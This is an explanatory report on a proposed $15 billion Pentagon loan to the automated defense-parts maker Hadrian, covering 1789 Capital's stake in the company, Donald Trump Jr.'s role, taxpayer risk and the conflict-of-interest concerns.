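# Donald Trump Jr.'s 1789 Capital and the proposed Pentagon loan to Hadrian Automation

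## What are Hadrian, 1789 Capital and the Pentagon's lending office?

In late November 2026 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) was considering a $15 billion loan to Hadrian Automation, a California company that makes precision parts for defense and aerospace in factories run with AI software and robots. *A Startup Tied to Donald Trump Jr.* (Faturechi and Davis, 2026) broke the story on 24 November for the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica. Hadrian's investors include 1789 Capital, the venture capital firm where Donald Trump Jr., the president's eldest son, is a partner. A Pentagon spokesperson disputed the $15 billion figure and said the talks were in "early stages", according to *Pentagon Weighs Loan of Up to $15 Billion to Hadrian Automation* (2026), a summary on the hedge-fund news site HedgeCo. The Pentagon had announced no loan by 5 December.

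The money would come from the Office of Strategic Capital (OSC), a Pentagon office that lends to companies in industries important to national security.

### Hadrian

Chris Power, an Australian, founded Hadrian in November 2020 and is still its chief executive. Rudansky, Harrison and Senthil's profile, *Hadrian*, traces the idea to a few weeks that Power spent in a Dallas hostel, cold-calling plant managers, after he moved to the United States in 2018. (The venture firm Contrary published the profile, whose performance figures come mostly from Hadrian or Power.) He learned that parts for rockets and fighter jets came from thousands of small machine shops. About 90 percent of such shops have fewer than 20 employees, and the average operator is 63 years old. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that Power was also worried about competition between the United States and China.

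In 2019 Power set up a private equity firm to buy and automate these shops, but he later gave up the plan. An old shop may have 40 different machines, each running its own code, and he concluded that no software could manage them all. He decided to build new factories with standard machines instead.

Customers send Hadrian a drawing or a 3D computer model. Engineers review it with software that returns a price, a delivery date and a recommendation on whether to take the job. Once Hadrian accepts, another program turns the design into G-code, the instructions for a computer-controlled cutting machine. This programming takes a couple of hours. In most shops, a skilled machinist programs the machine for each order, often several times.

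Robot arms move raw metal around the floor and hold it during some of the cuts. A storage system that staff call "the big parking lot" feeds the machines after the workers have gone home and keeps the finished parts until morning. A single part can need 40 to 200 different cutting tools, and a laser scans each one for wear whenever the machine changes it, which a good machinist would judge by eye. At the end, a measuring machine checks the part to within microns, or thousandths of a millimeter. Hadrian calls its factory software Opus in *The Future of American Production*.

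Power aims to automate 70 to 80 percent of a factory and leave the rest to people, because automating every last step "would take a decade". Technicians follow step-by-step instructions from the software, put the block of metal in place and start the machine. Hadrian claims that former baristas, nurses and bus drivers can learn the work in 30 days, and that fewer than one in ten of its manufacturing staff had been in a machine shop before their job interview.

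Hadrian's job advertisements suggest that claim shouldn't be taken too broadly. *CNC Machining Technicians & Operators* (2026), posted in May, asks for machining experience. *CAM Programmer* asks for people who have already programmed cutting machines for high-precision parts, and who will write instructions that newcomers can follow. So some of the machinist's skill has moved to programmers rather than into software.

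Hadrian sells individual parts, installs production lines in customers' plants, and offers to design and run whole factories for them. It works with Lockheed Martin, RTX and Anduril, according to Axios' *Hadrian raises $1.37B amid surging defense-production demand* (2026). In August 2026 it had four sites totaling just under 3 million square feet, as Washington Technology's *Hadrian fetches $1.37B to add more automation-intensive factories* (2026) reported. The table also includes the small workshop in Hawthorne where the company began.

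| Factory | Place | Square feet | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory 1 | Hawthorne, California | 20,000 | First workshop; not on Hadrian's current list |
| Factory 2 | Torrance, California | 100,000 | In production |
| Factory X | Torrance, California | – | Research and development |
| Factory 3 | Mesa, Arizona | 270,000 | Opened January 2026 |
| Factory 4 | Cherokee, Alabama | 2.2 million | Opened March 2026; first parts due by the end of 2026 |

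Only Factory 2 has a production record of any length, and its age is uncertain. Hadrian's *What We Build* dates the plant to 2022, but Power told Breaking Defense (2025) that the company launched it in 2024.

Hadrian's Alabama plant will make submarine components, with part of the money coming from the Navy. It makes up about three quarters of the company's total space, which Marine Link's *Hadrian Opens Alabama Facility to Support Submarine Production* (2026) puts at roughly 2.85 million square feet. The ribbon-cutting was on 20 March. Breaking Defense's *Navy, Hadrian launch partnership, open facility to build submarine parts* (2026) reports that Hadrian expected to start making parts there by the end of 2026. The U.S. Navy's *Advanced Shipbuilding 'Factory of the Future' Opens in Alabama* (2026) gives a schedule of 18 to 24 months from the start of the project to full-rate production.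 In that time Hadrian has to set up the lines, qualify the components and satisfy the Navy's submarine safety program.

There are few published figures on Hadrian's output. Rudansky and colleagues put Torrance's output at about 10,000 unique parts a month, with roughly one operator for every ten machines. Power told them that the machines run 75 to 80 percent of the time, against about 30 percent in ordinary aerospace manufacturing. Revenue was $3 million in 2023, which Hadrian counts as its first year of selling, and the company expected about $30 million for 2024. In July 2025 Hadrian announced tenfold growth in a year (Hadrian, 2025), which may be the same increase it had expected for 2024. These figures don't show how many parts passed inspection or arrived on time, or whether Hadrian made a profit.

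Faturechi and Davis described Hadrian as a contractor with "a largely untested track record", which may be unfair. The company has made flight parts for paying customers for several years, and Lockheed Martin has let it run a production cell inside one of Lockheed's missile plants, according to 256 Today's *Inside Hadrian's $2.4 billion Factory 4*. In July 2025 Hadrian promised to open its Mesa factory in January 2026, and Manufacturing Dive reported an opening that month.

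But the loan would pay for a dozen factories, and Hadrian has little experience running more than one. As late as December 2025, the company description in a Lockheed Martin (2025) press release listed only one operating factory, in Torrance. In February 2024, Power predicted that about 30 percent of what worked there would fail at the next site and take three months to fix. Hiring is another unknown, since Power planned in August 2026 to go from 700 employees to 2,000 within a year. Pentagon staff questioned whether Hadrian could expand and hire fast enough, according to documents cited by ProPublica.

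The phrase is therefore too harsh on Hadrian as a maker of small precision parts, but it is accurate for Hadrian as a builder of many large factories at once.

### 1789 Capital

1789 Capital is a venture capital firm in Palm Beach, Florida. Its founders are Omeed Malik, a former banker, and Christopher Buskirk, who ran the conservative website American Greatness. Malik is the firm's president and Buskirk is its chief investment officer.

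Accounts differ on whether 1789 Capital's founders started it in 2022 or 2023. House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026), in a letter of 26 August demanding the firm's records, give 2023 and cite a *Wall Street Journal* article from October of that year whose headline called the firm new. So 2023 is the better date for the launch, though the founders may have registered the company earlier. The letter is partisan. Its figures mostly come from press reports, which its footnotes identify.

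1789 Capital markets itself as "funding the next chapter of American Exceptionalism". At first it invested in "anti-woke" businesses, which court customers who dislike progressive politics in companies. One was Tucker Carlson's media company. The Democrats also list Public Square, an online marketplace, and GrabAGun, which sells firearms by smartphone. They wrote that Public Square lost 97 percent of its value after 1789 Capital took it public.

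The firm's lawyers denied this. Axios' *1789 Capital fires back at Congressional inquiry* explained that Public Square went public by merging with Colombier Acquisition Corp., a separate shell company that Malik led. The firm also attributes its success to an investment thesis that predates the 2024 election. Its later investments include the weapons maker Anduril and, since 2025, Hadrian.

Trump Jr. became a partner on 9 November 2024, four days after the election. According to the firm's website, he helps find new investments, raise capital and set strategy.

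The firm's assets have grown steeply since then, though sources disagree on the starting point. The Democrats wrote that it managed around $150 million before Trump Jr. arrived, while Axios reported a few hundred million dollars around the time he joined. The footnote for the $150 million leads back to the October 2023 article, so that figure is probably a year too old and Axios' is the better baseline. The Democrats also cited a September 2025 Reuters report of assets above $1 billion, and Axios has since confirmed a total of more than $3 billion. That is a twentyfold rise from $150 million, or a tenfold rise if the starting point was $300 million.

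These sums are assets under management, which include outside investors' money and any gains on it. By 30 June 2026 the firm's main fund had returned roughly 200 percent, enough to turn $1 into $3, according to a *New York Times* figure cited by the Democrats. That is about ten times the average for venture firms founded in 2023. Much of the gain probably exists only on paper, since venture funds usually value a holding by the price of the company's latest funding round and have to sell before they can pay investors.

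### The Office of Strategic Capital

The Pentagon set up the Office of Strategic Capital (OSC) in 2022, and Congress gave it a loan program. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, explained the reasoning at the committee's 24 February 2026 hearing, *To Receive Testimony on Rebuilding American Critical Minerals Supply Chains*. He said his committee had created the program three years earlier, during the Biden administration. The hearing was about minerals, and Wicker focused on China, which supplies more than 70 percent of American rare earth imports and twice threatened to cut them off in 2025. He said the United States did not need to outspend China, because it could draw on its private capital markets.

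Unlike an ordinary defense contract, an OSC loan does not buy goods for the Pentagon. The company borrows money to build capacity and must repay it. The office also offers loan guarantees, under which the government repays a private lender if the borrower cannot. Companies it has backed include Vulcan Elements, which makes rare earth magnets, and Performance Drone Works, a drone maker. Hadrian makes parts for munitions, drones and submarines, so it is a natural candidate by industry, if not necessarily by size.

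A $15 billion loan from the Pentagon's lending office would have been hard to imagine before the 2025 budget reconciliation law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, gave the office a $100 billion loan limit. The limit caps lending and does not provide that sum in cash. Hadrian's proposed loan would take up 15 percent of it.

The law is clearer on Pentagon loans than on share purchases. Wicker told the hearing that Congress had "spoken clearly" on some of the Pentagon's financial tools, such as the OSC loan program, but that little law exists on equity investments. Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, called the legal basis for the Pentagon's recent share purchases questionable. A loan can lead to share ownership. When the Pentagon lent to Vulcan, it also received warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price.

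Pentagon staff first vet a company that applies for a loan, which usually takes months, Common Dreams reported, citing an earlier ProPublica investigation. The director of OSC then has to sign off on the loan. In 2025 the Pentagon was considering dozens of companies for funding, according to ProPublica.

The office may then announce a conditional commitment, a public promise to lend if the borrower meets stated conditions. Performance Drone Works received one for up to $820 million, and Manufacturing Today's *The Pentagon’s $820 million bet on America’s drone factories* describes the financial, legal and technical conditions the company still had to meet to get the money. The parties close the loan only after the borrower has met the conditions, and no money is paid out before closing. As of 5 December 2026, the Pentagon had not announced even a conditional commitment to Hadrian.

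## How large is the proposed loan, and what could taxpayers lose?

If the $15 billion figure is right, the loan would be ten times the largest loan OSC has publicly offered any company. Faturechi and Davis took the figure from interviews and Pentagon records. The possible loss is harder to estimate because it depends on terms the Pentagon has not announced, such as the interest rate, the collateral and how much Hadrian could draw before its new factories earn anything.

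### What ProPublica reported

According to Pentagon documents summarized in the Daily Beast by Kimmins (2026), in *Pentagon Plots Jaw-Dropping Deal for Don Jr.-Backed Firm*, the loan would pay for a dozen "automated factories" to make more munitions, drones and other equipment. Hadrian would build them with other defense companies and perhaps commercial ones. The plan also covers submarine components, according to Dewey (2026), in *As Audits and Investigations Loom, the Pentagon Negotiates a $15B Loan*, published in the trade publication Tectonic.

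A White House official said that Hadrian had approached the Pentagon with the proposal, according to Raw Story's *Alarm bells as Don Jr.-linked startup* (2026). Pentagon staff doubted that the company could hire fast enough. Hadrian's target of 2,000 employees averages 500 for each of its four sites, so a dozen more factories would need roughly 6,000 more people, though the existing sites differ so much in size that the true number could be far from this. Hadrian's 30-day training would help it find machine operators, but not experienced programmers.

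Congress barred OSC from financing projects with only military uses, so the factories would also need a nonmilitary use. Raw Story reported that, according to one Pentagon document, the Hadrian factories could shift to commercial work. That may be enough to satisfy the ban, since a machine that cuts submarine valves can also cut valves for a chemical plant. Still, a signed commercial customer would be much stronger evidence of commercial use than a possible switch. Dewey noted that OSC had already begun lending to companies with few commercial prospects.

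A former official familiar with OSC thought the problem went beyond Hadrian, saying some senior leaders wanted to use the office "as a pot of money for deals that exceed its mandate". The official also warned that such a large loan could damage OSC's credibility with the incoming Congress.

ProPublica updated its article on the evening of 26 November, Washington time, but did not change the $15 billion figure or the opening account. The update probably added a reply from Hadrian, since Raw Story wrote on 25 November that the company had not responded to ProPublica, and other outlets were reporting its response by 27 November.

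### What the Pentagon and Hadrian dispute

The Pentagon's spokesperson disputed the $15 billion figure, but the Pentagon had not published its own by 5 December. Even a much smaller loan could far exceed OSC's largest public commitment, which is $1.5 billion to the semiconductor company Wolfspeed. A $10 billion loan to Hadrian would be almost seven times that, and a $5 billion loan more than three times.

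The spokesperson also said that the size under discussion was not extraordinary, because the Pentagon had agreed to other multibillion-dollar deals that it had not yet announced. If true, this would weaken the "ten times" comparison, which is based on public deals. But "multibillion" could mean $2 billion or $12 billion, and outsiders can't check the claim without names and amounts. Large unannounced loans would also use up part of OSC's $100 billion limit and add to the total risk to taxpayers.

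The Pentagon's third point, that the talks are at an early stage, is easier to accept. *Pentagon Weighs Historic $15 Billion Loan to AI Defense Startup Hadrian* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a Pakistani technology site, reports that an administration official called the proposal "extremely early stage". Early talks can end in a smaller loan, stricter terms or no loan at all. They are also the best time for outsiders to object, because the government has not yet promised anything.

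Hadrian told reporters that ProPublica had mischaracterized the talks and that the proposal involved a consortium of manufacturers from across American industry rather than a single company. The Intellectualist (2026), in *Trump Jr.-Linked Startup Could Get $15 Billion Loan*, gave a similar account of the company's position. Hadrian's reply is partly consistent with ProPublica's report, since the Pentagon documents already mentioned partner companies.

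A consortium could change the risk a great deal, depending on who signs the loan:

- Hadrian could borrow all the money and hire the other manufacturers as partners or suppliers. The Pentagon would then depend on Hadrian for repayment, and the consortium would offer it little protection.
- Each manufacturer could borrow its own share. One failure would then cost the government only part of the money, and Hadrian's loan might be far smaller than $15 billion.
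- The partners could set up a new company to own the factories and borrow against them. Lenders call this project finance. The government could seize the factories after a default, but it could not usually pursue the partners for the rest unless they had guaranteed the debt.

In the reply Faisal reported, Hadrian did not name the other members or say how the money would be divided. Without those details, it is reasonable to treat $15 billion as the size of the whole program and Hadrian's share as unknown.

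### How the loan compares with Hadrian's size

Hadrian (2026) announced on 6 August that it had raised $1.37 billion by selling new shares. The sale valued the company at $7.87 billion, according to GovCon Wire's *Hadrian Secures $1.4B in Series D Funding Round*. The reported loan is 1.9 times that valuation.

This comparison is not the best test of whether Hadrian could repay, because the government could not collect a debt from a valuation. A valuation is the latest share price multiplied by the number of shares. It reflects what investors hope the company will earn, and it could fall sharply if a factory failed.

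The $1.37 billion that investors paid is a better guide to how much private money backs the plan. It equals about 9 cents per dollar of the proposed loan, and Hadrian needs some of it for its existing factories. By law, the Energy Department can guarantee loans covering at most 80 percent of a clean-energy project's cost. Under the same limit, $15 billion of lending would require $3.75 billion from other sources, almost three times what Hadrian raised in August.

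At an assumed interest rate of 5 percent, Hadrian would also owe $750 million a year in interest on the full $15 billion, 25 times the revenue it expected for 2024. Sales have surely grown since, and the Navy committed up to $900 million to Hadrian for submarine parts in March 2026, but that money will arrive over several years. Lenders often let a borrower delay interest payments while it builds, but this leaves more to repay later. Either way, the money would have to come from the new factories rather than the present business.

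The cost per factory also needs explaining. Divided equally, $15 billion gives each of the 12 factories $1.25 billion. Defense Daily's *Hadrian Launches AI-Powered Maritime Industrial Base Factory, Starts with Sub Focus* described a $2.4 billion partnership between Hadrian and the Navy for three factories, or $800 million each. The new factories would therefore cost 56 percent more on average. (The local outlet 256 Today attached the whole $2.4 billion to the first of the three, in Alabama. If it was right, the new factories would cost about half as much as that one.)

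Hadrian's Mesa factory cost $200 million, according to BriefGlance's *Hadrian Fortifies Leadership to Build America’s Future Arsenal*, a business-news article that doesn't break down the figure. Each of the dozen proposed factories would cost more than six times as much.

The price may still be reasonable. A munitions plant may need explosives handling, test equipment and safety zones that a machine shop in Arizona does not. The loan could also cover wages and raw materials before the first sales, or equipment for the partner companies. But the gap is wide enough that OSC should ask for a separate budget for each factory before it agrees to a total.

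### How the loan compares with other federal loans

OSC has moved quickly from small loans to large ones. Its first call for loan applications, in 2024, offered companies $10 million to $150 million for equipment. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, noted in a letter to the Pentagon that the $620 million loan to the magnet maker Vulcan Elements was reportedly the largest OSC had ever awarded. OSC has since made a commitment to Wolfspeed that is more than twice as large. Hadrian's loan would be 24 times the size of Vulcan's.

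The table compares the proposal with OSC's main public deals and some of the largest loans from the Energy Department, the agency with the most experience lending to industry. Several of the OSC deals are only conditional commitments.

| Lender | Borrower | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon (proposed) | Hadrian, possibly with partners | $15 billion | A dozen automated factories |
| Pentagon | Wolfspeed | $1.5 billion | Semiconductor components |
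| Pentagon | Sila | $1.4 billion | Battery materials |
| Pentagon | Performance Drone Works | $820 million | Drone components |
| Pentagon | Vulcan Elements | $620 million | Rare earth magnets |
| Pentagon | Phoenix Tailings | $500 million | Rare earths |
| Pentagon | Neros | $450 million | Drones |
| Pentagon | MP Materials | $150 million | Rare earths |
| Energy Department | Two Southern Company utilities | $26.5 billion | Power plants and grid |
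| Energy Department | Pacific Gas & Electric | $15 billion | Power plants and grid |
| Energy Department | BlueOval SK (Ford and SK On) | $9.6 billion | Battery factories |
| Energy Department | Rivian | $6.6 billion | Electric-vehicle factory |

The Hadrian loan would be almost three times as large as the seven OSC deals in the table combined, which total $5.4 billion. Its purpose would be less unusual. The loan to Performance Drone Works is meant to create a large domestic source of parts for the whole American drone industry, according to Law360's *DOD Pledges $820M Loan For Drone Parts Manufacturing*, and Hadrian would also make parts for many other companies.

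ProPublica's description of the loan as one of the largest in American history is accurate if emergency lending is excluded. Only a few loans to build things are as large as the one proposed for Hadrian. The government has lent more in financial emergencies, as in September 2008, when the Federal Reserve offered the insurer AIG $85 billion.

The companies that received the Energy Department's biggest loans were also much safer borrowers than Hadrian. Southern Company and Pacific Gas & Electric each take in more than $20 billion a year, and state regulators let them recover approved costs from millions of customers who have few other places to buy electricity. BlueOval SK was a new company, but Ford and the Korean battery maker SK On backed it.

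Of the loans in the table, Rivian's is the closest match to the one proposed for Hadrian. Rivian was a young manufacturer that had never made an annual profit, and it wanted federal money for a large factory. But it had sales of about $5 billion in 2024, the year before its loan closed, and it borrowed less than half of what the Pentagon is reportedly considering for Hadrian. No loan in the table gave as much as $15 billion to a company as small as Hadrian.

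### How the government would estimate the cost

The government expects a $15 billion loan to be repaid. The Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990 therefore requires agencies to budget for what a loan is likely to cost over its whole life, rather than the full amount lent.

Officials first forecast every payment between the government and the borrower, including the money lent, interest, fees, repayments and any money recovered after a default. They then convert future payments into today's dollars, using the interest rates on Treasury debt of similar length. If the government is expected to pay out more than it gets back, the difference is the loan's "subsidy cost". An agency cannot make the loan until Congress has provided enough money to cover that cost. The agency borrows the rest of the loan amount from the Treasury.

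Suppose Hadrian borrowed the full $15 billion and had a 20 percent chance of default, and the government would recover half the money if it defaulted. These numbers are invented, and the Pentagon has published no estimate.

Expected loss = $15 billion × 20% × 50% = $1.5 billion

That sum is an average. The government would lose nothing in four cases out of five and $7.5 billion in the fifth. That loss would be about 14 times the $535 million loan that the Energy Department guaranteed for Solyndra, a solar company whose 2011 bankruptcy became a political scandal.

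The estimate changes quickly with the assumptions:

| Chance of default | Recover 70% | Recover 50% | Recover 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.45 billion | $0.75 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 20% | $0.9 billion | $1.5 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 40% | $1.8 billion | $3 billion | $4.8 billion |

If Hadrian failed, the government might recover a fairly large part of the loan, because other manufacturers could buy the company's standard cutting machines. But it might have a dozen factories to sell at once, probably when demand for military parts had fallen. Special equipment for munitions would have few buyers.

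The $1.5 billion leaves out timing and interest. If the loss came after five years and the Treasury's interest rate was 4.5 percent, it would be worth about $1.2 billion today. Interest could reduce the cost further. If Hadrian paid one percentage point more than the Treasury pays to borrow, the difference on $15 billion would be $150 million a year, or $1.5 billion over ten years if Hadrian made every payment and repaid the principal at the end. At a high enough rate, officials could estimate that the loan would cost taxpayers nothing, but Hadrian would then have less reason to want it, since a low interest rate is much of its appeal.

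Paying out the money in stages could protect taxpayers more than anything else. If OSC financed four factories first, about $5 billion would be at risk. If those factories failed and the government recovered half, the loss would be $2.5 billion rather than $7.5 billion. OSC could make each later payment depend on output, quality and signed orders from the factories already built.

However, conditions protect taxpayers only if officials enforce them. Faturechi (2026) reported on 4 December, in *US gave $35 million payout to Don Jr. company that didn’t qualify*, that the Commerce Department had recently paid Vulcan $35 million even though the company had not met requirements tied to the money.

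#### Is there enough money to cover the risk?

The 2025 law that let OSC lend up to $100 billion provided $500 million to cover the subsidy cost, or half a cent per dollar of loans at that limit. That is enough to support the full $100 billion only if officials judge the average loan to be very safe, or charge enough interest and fees to make up for the risk.

Hadrian's proportionate share of the $500 million would be $75 million. If the government recovered half the money after a default, and leaving aside interest and timing, $75 million would cover the expected loss only if the risk of default were no more than 1 percent. At the 20 percent risk in the hypothetical case above, the cost would be three times the entire $500 million. Congress may add money, and an interest rate favorable to the government would reduce the shortfall, but a cautious estimate of the cost of lending to a young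 company still seems unlikely to fit within the available funds.

So OSC would have a strong incentive to make optimistic estimates. The White House budget office oversees them, which limits how far an agency can go, but a low estimate has few immediate consequences. Agencies revise the figures every year, and if a loan turns out worse than expected, the 1990 law automatically provides the extra money without another vote in Congress.

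A known weakness of the official method under the 1990 law is that it doesn't include a charge for the risk that many borrowers will fail at the same time, often when the economy is weak. A private lender would demand payment for this risk. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on spending, has long published alternative "fair-value" estimates for federal loans that include it. The Hadrian loan would almost certainly look more expensive by the fair-value method.

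### The Pentagon as both lender and customer

Former defense officials objected to the loan's structure as well as its size. They told ProPublica that the loan would bind the Pentagon and Hadrian together in a way that could conflict with long-standing guidance on protecting taxpayer money.

The guidance that best fits their description is Circular A-129, the White House budget office's rules for federal credit programs. Under it, agencies should lend only where private lenders would not provide the money on reasonable terms, and should check that the borrower is likely to repay. Business borrowers should have substantial money of their own at risk, and the government should not be repaid after other creditors if the borrower fails. Hadrian's proposal may not meet the rule on borrowers' own money, given the 9 cents on the dollar calculated above. Whether it would breach the other rules depends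 on terms still under discussion.

The circular is guidance, and budget officials can allow exceptions. A conflict with it would be a reason to change the deal or explain it publicly, but would not by itself make the loan illegal.

The former officials' deeper worry, according to The Intellectualist, was that the loan could distort future contracting decisions. Hadrian would need orders to repay it, and many of those orders would come from the Pentagon, which would then have a financial reason to favor Hadrian over other bidders. If a competitor made a slightly better bid for missile parts, choosing it would save the Pentagon money on the parts but might push Hadrian closer to defaulting on billions of dollars.

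*Pentagon Weighs a $15 BILLION Loan to Trump Family Company* (Erfan, 2026), from a strongly anti-Trump newsletter, called the arrangement a loop in which taxpayers fund the company, the government gives it contracts, and the company repays the loan with the contract money. The word "loop" makes the arrangement sound worse than it has to be. If Hadrian delivers good parts at a fair price, taxpayers get both the parts and their money back.

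The Pentagon could hide a bad loan by overpaying Hadrian for parts. If Hadrian were about to miss a $200 million loan payment, the Pentagon could pay it $200 million more for parts, and Hadrian could then pay on time. The official record would show a healthy loan, while the loss would move to the budget for submarines or missiles. To detect this, auditors would have to compare Hadrian's prices with those of other suppliers.

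The Pentagon could also find it harder to enforce the loan terms strictly. If Hadrian made critical submarine parts, officials might hesitate to seize a factory or force the company into bankruptcy, since that could delay the submarines. Hadrian's owners would know this when they negotiated. If OSC took warrants, as it did with Vulcan, the Pentagon could become a part owner as well as a lender and customer.

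How serious this is depends on how much Hadrian could sell elsewhere. Hadrian also makes parts for Lockheed Martin, RTX and Anduril, so Faisal went too far in describing the federal government as effectively its only major customer. But those companies sell much of what they make to the Pentagon, so a cut in military spending would hurt many of Hadrian's customers at once. The factories' commercial uses therefore matter for repaying the loan as well as for complying with the legal ban on purely military projects.

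In 2009 Congress barred the Energy Department, with some exceptions, from guaranteeing loans for projects that expected other federal money, including from contracts to buy what the projects produced. The restriction does not apply to OSC, but it shows that lawmakers saw the risk of one part of the government lending to a project while another part pays it.

The Pentagon can reply that it has always been deeply involved with its suppliers. It pays contractors in advance for work in progress, and the Army owns ammunition plants that private companies run. If the Pentagon needs new factories, it will pay for them somehow, and with a loan it should at least get the money back.

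That is a fair defense of lending in general, but a weaker one for this loan. The Army keeps its ammunition plants whatever happens to the companies that run them, whereas Hadrian and its partners would presumably own the new factories. Their shareholders would keep most of the profits if the plan worked, while taxpayers would bear much of the loss if it failed.

Some safeguards would help. OSC could keep its staff apart from the officials who award contracts, and the Pentagon could disclose Hadrian's prices alongside competing bids, at least to auditors. The most useful safeguard would be to require Hadrian to sell part of its output to commercial customers. Those sales would give Hadrian income that the Pentagon did not control and would be an independent sign that its parts were worth their price.

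### The case for lending

The strongest argument for the loan is that the United States needs more factories than private investors are likely to build. A senator said at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in January 2025 that more than 20,000 suppliers had left Navy shipbuilding in the previous 20 years. The Navy wants two new Virginia-class attack submarines a year, but shipyards were completing only about 1.2 a year in 2025. A missing valve or pump can delay a submarine worth billions of dollars, so extra capacity to make small parts can be worth much more to the Navy than the parts themselves.

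Labor is also scarce. Power told SiliconANGLE (2025) that demand from the defense industry was growing while shipyards and submarine builders lacked skilled workers. His company, Hadrian, claims that its system makes workers ten times as productive on average. Power has an obvious interest in this argument, but if automation achieved even a small part of that gain, it would help with a shortage that money alone cannot quickly fix, because machinists take years to train.

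Private lenders have good reasons to avoid such factories. The Pentagon may want enough capacity for a war, but in peacetime it buys far fewer munitions than a factory built for wartime could make. Congress usually approves spending a year at a time and can cancel programs. A bank that financed the factory would risk years of low orders and gain nothing from the country's greater security. Government lending can fill this gap. As Dewey explained, OSC exists to replace expensive venture capital with cheap federal loans, in the hope that companies will grow enough to attract private money and large contracts.

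Hadrian's fundraising complicates this argument. JPMorganChase and Apollo bought shares in the August round, according to *Pentagon Weighs Loan of Up to $15 Billion to Hadrian Automation*, and both firms are also large lenders. Shareholders can accept more risk than lenders because they share in the profits, so this does not prove that a bank would finance a dozen factories. It does suggest that Hadrian should have to look for private loans first, and that OSC could ask private lenders to take part of the risk. If they agreed to lend alongside the government on the same terms, taxpayers would have some evidence that the plan was sound.

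The scale is also harder to justify than the purpose. A national shortage of parts is a reason to finance more factories, but not necessarily 12 at once through one company. OSC could spread the money among several manufacturers, which would keep more competitors in business and limit the damage if one failed. Hadrian's proposal might already do some of this if the consortium is a group of independent borrowers.

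If the Pentagon lent for two factories and watched them for three years before paying for more, it could lose time that it would badly need in a war. But within months it should have much better evidence of whether Hadrian can run a large factory far from its home in California, because the company's Alabama plant was due to make its first parts at the end of 2026. In the meantime, the Pentagon could prepare sites and contracts for the other factories.

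## Who owns Hadrian, and what could Donald Trump Jr. gain?

If the loan made Hadrian more valuable, the gain would go to its shareholders: its founder, some of its staff and at least 18 outside investors. One of those investors, 1789 Capital, has taken part in three funding rounds since July 2025. The firm has not disclosed the size of its stake or Trump Jr.'s share of its profits, so outsiders can only estimate what he might make. Under the assumptions below, if Hadrian's value doubled, one partner at 1789 Capital would gain roughly $2 million to $20 million.

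### Hadrian's funding rounds

| Date | Round | Amount | Valuation | Lead investors | 1789 Capital's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From April 2021 | Seed and Series A | About $100 million | – | – | None |
| February 2024 | Series B | $117 million | – | – | None |
| July 2025 | Series C | $260 million | Not announced | Founders Fund, Lux Capital | New investor |
| January 2026 | Expansion round | Not announced | $1.6 billion | T. Rowe Price | Participant |
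| August 2026 | Series D | $1.37 billion | $7.87 billion | JPMorganChase and five others | "Major participation" |

The $100 million figure for the earliest rounds is Hadrian's total disclosed funding up to July 2025 minus its Series B and C rounds. Komo's *How much has Hadrian raised?*, a company directory page, puts that total at $477 million. Cooley, a law firm that advised Hadrian, confirms the size and date of both rounds in *Hadrian Partners With T. Rowe Price to Accelerate the Reindustrialization of America* (2026).

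1789 Capital first invested in the Series C round, eight months after Trump Jr. became a partner. Hadrian's announcement named only the lead investors, but in *Hadrian Raises $260M Series C*, the newsletter Sourcery, which interviewed Chris Power at the time, listed 1789 Capital and Altimeter as new investors. Power said the round took about three weeks from the first pitch to signed terms. Hadrian also arranged a loan for new factories through Morgan Stanley, but did not announce its size.

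Hadrian (2026) announced its next funding round on 9 January and again listed 1789 Capital among the investors. Accounts advised by the fund manager T. Rowe Price led the round.

The August round was much larger. Baillie Gifford, Valor Equity Partners, WCM Investment Management, 137 Ventures and Washington Harbour Partners co-led it, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), Hadrian's law firm for the deal. JPMorganChase joined them as "anchor co-lead". Its money came through a $1.5 trillion program for industries that the bank considers important to security, according to Washington Technology.

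Hadrian used the phrase "major participation by 1789 Capital," which suggests a large investment, but it gave no number. The same sentence then lists Morgan Stanley Wealth Management and funds managed by Apollo, and Hadrian may have meant "major" to cover them too.

Hadrian's valuation rose almost fivefold between January and August (The Next Web, 2026). Its share price probably rose about fourfold, because $1.37 billion of the $7.87 billion August valuation was cash from new investors. Without that cash, the valuation was $6.5 billion, or 4.1 times the January figure. At that rate, $10 million of shares bought in January would have been worth about $41 million by August.

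Federal money had probably helped raise the price before anyone reported the loan. Hadrian received nearly $1 billion in Navy and Army contracts in March, according to a letter from Democratic congressman Jamie Raskin that the Associated Press (2026) obtained. Investors were also paying high prices for other defense startups. The JPMorganChase group that anchored Hadrian's round co-led one that valued the weapons company Castelion at $13 billion, according to Davis Polk's *Castelion $800 million Series C financing*. That document does not name 1789 Capital among the investors.

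### How large is 1789 Capital's stake?

A spokesperson for 1789 Capital told Faturechi and Davis that the firm holds a "minority stake" in Hadrian, which could be anything below 50 percent. 1789 Capital takes only minority positions in the companies it backs, according to *Trump-linked venture fund 1789 Capital tops US$1 billion in assets* (2025), a Reuters investigation republished by BNN Bloomberg.

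The funding rounds allow a better estimate. Investors in the August round bought a combined 17 percent of Hadrian. If each of the six lead investors put in at least as much as 1789 Capital, then 1789 invested at most a seventh of the total, or $196 million, which would have bought 2.5 percent of the company.

1789 Capital also owns shares from the two earlier rounds. Reuters put the firm's typical investment at $5 million to $50 million. If it spent that much in total before August and paid January's share price, those shares would now be worth $20 million to $203 million, or 0.3 to 2.6 percent of Hadrian.

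1789 Capital's total stake is probably no more than about 5 percent, and it could be below 1 percent. It could exceed 5 percent if the firm invested more than its usual range, paid less than January's price in 2025, or outspent one of the lead investors in August. A stake of 10 percent would be surprising but not impossible.

#### What securities filings show

Two kinds of filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) cover firms like 1789 Capital, and neither requires a list of the private companies that a fund owns. A fund that raises money privately files a Form D, which gives its name, its managers and the amount. An investment adviser files a Form ADV, which covers the size of its business and the funds it runs.

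AUM13F's *1789 Capital Management LLC*, a page of data from such filings, puts the firm's assets at $861.2 million in 16 funds on 29 July 2025, twelve days after Hadrian announced its Series C round. None of the ten funds it names has Hadrian in its name, but several have code names, such as Odyssey and Patriot. The ten together held only $289 million, and the six funds it doesn't name held the remaining two thirds of the money.

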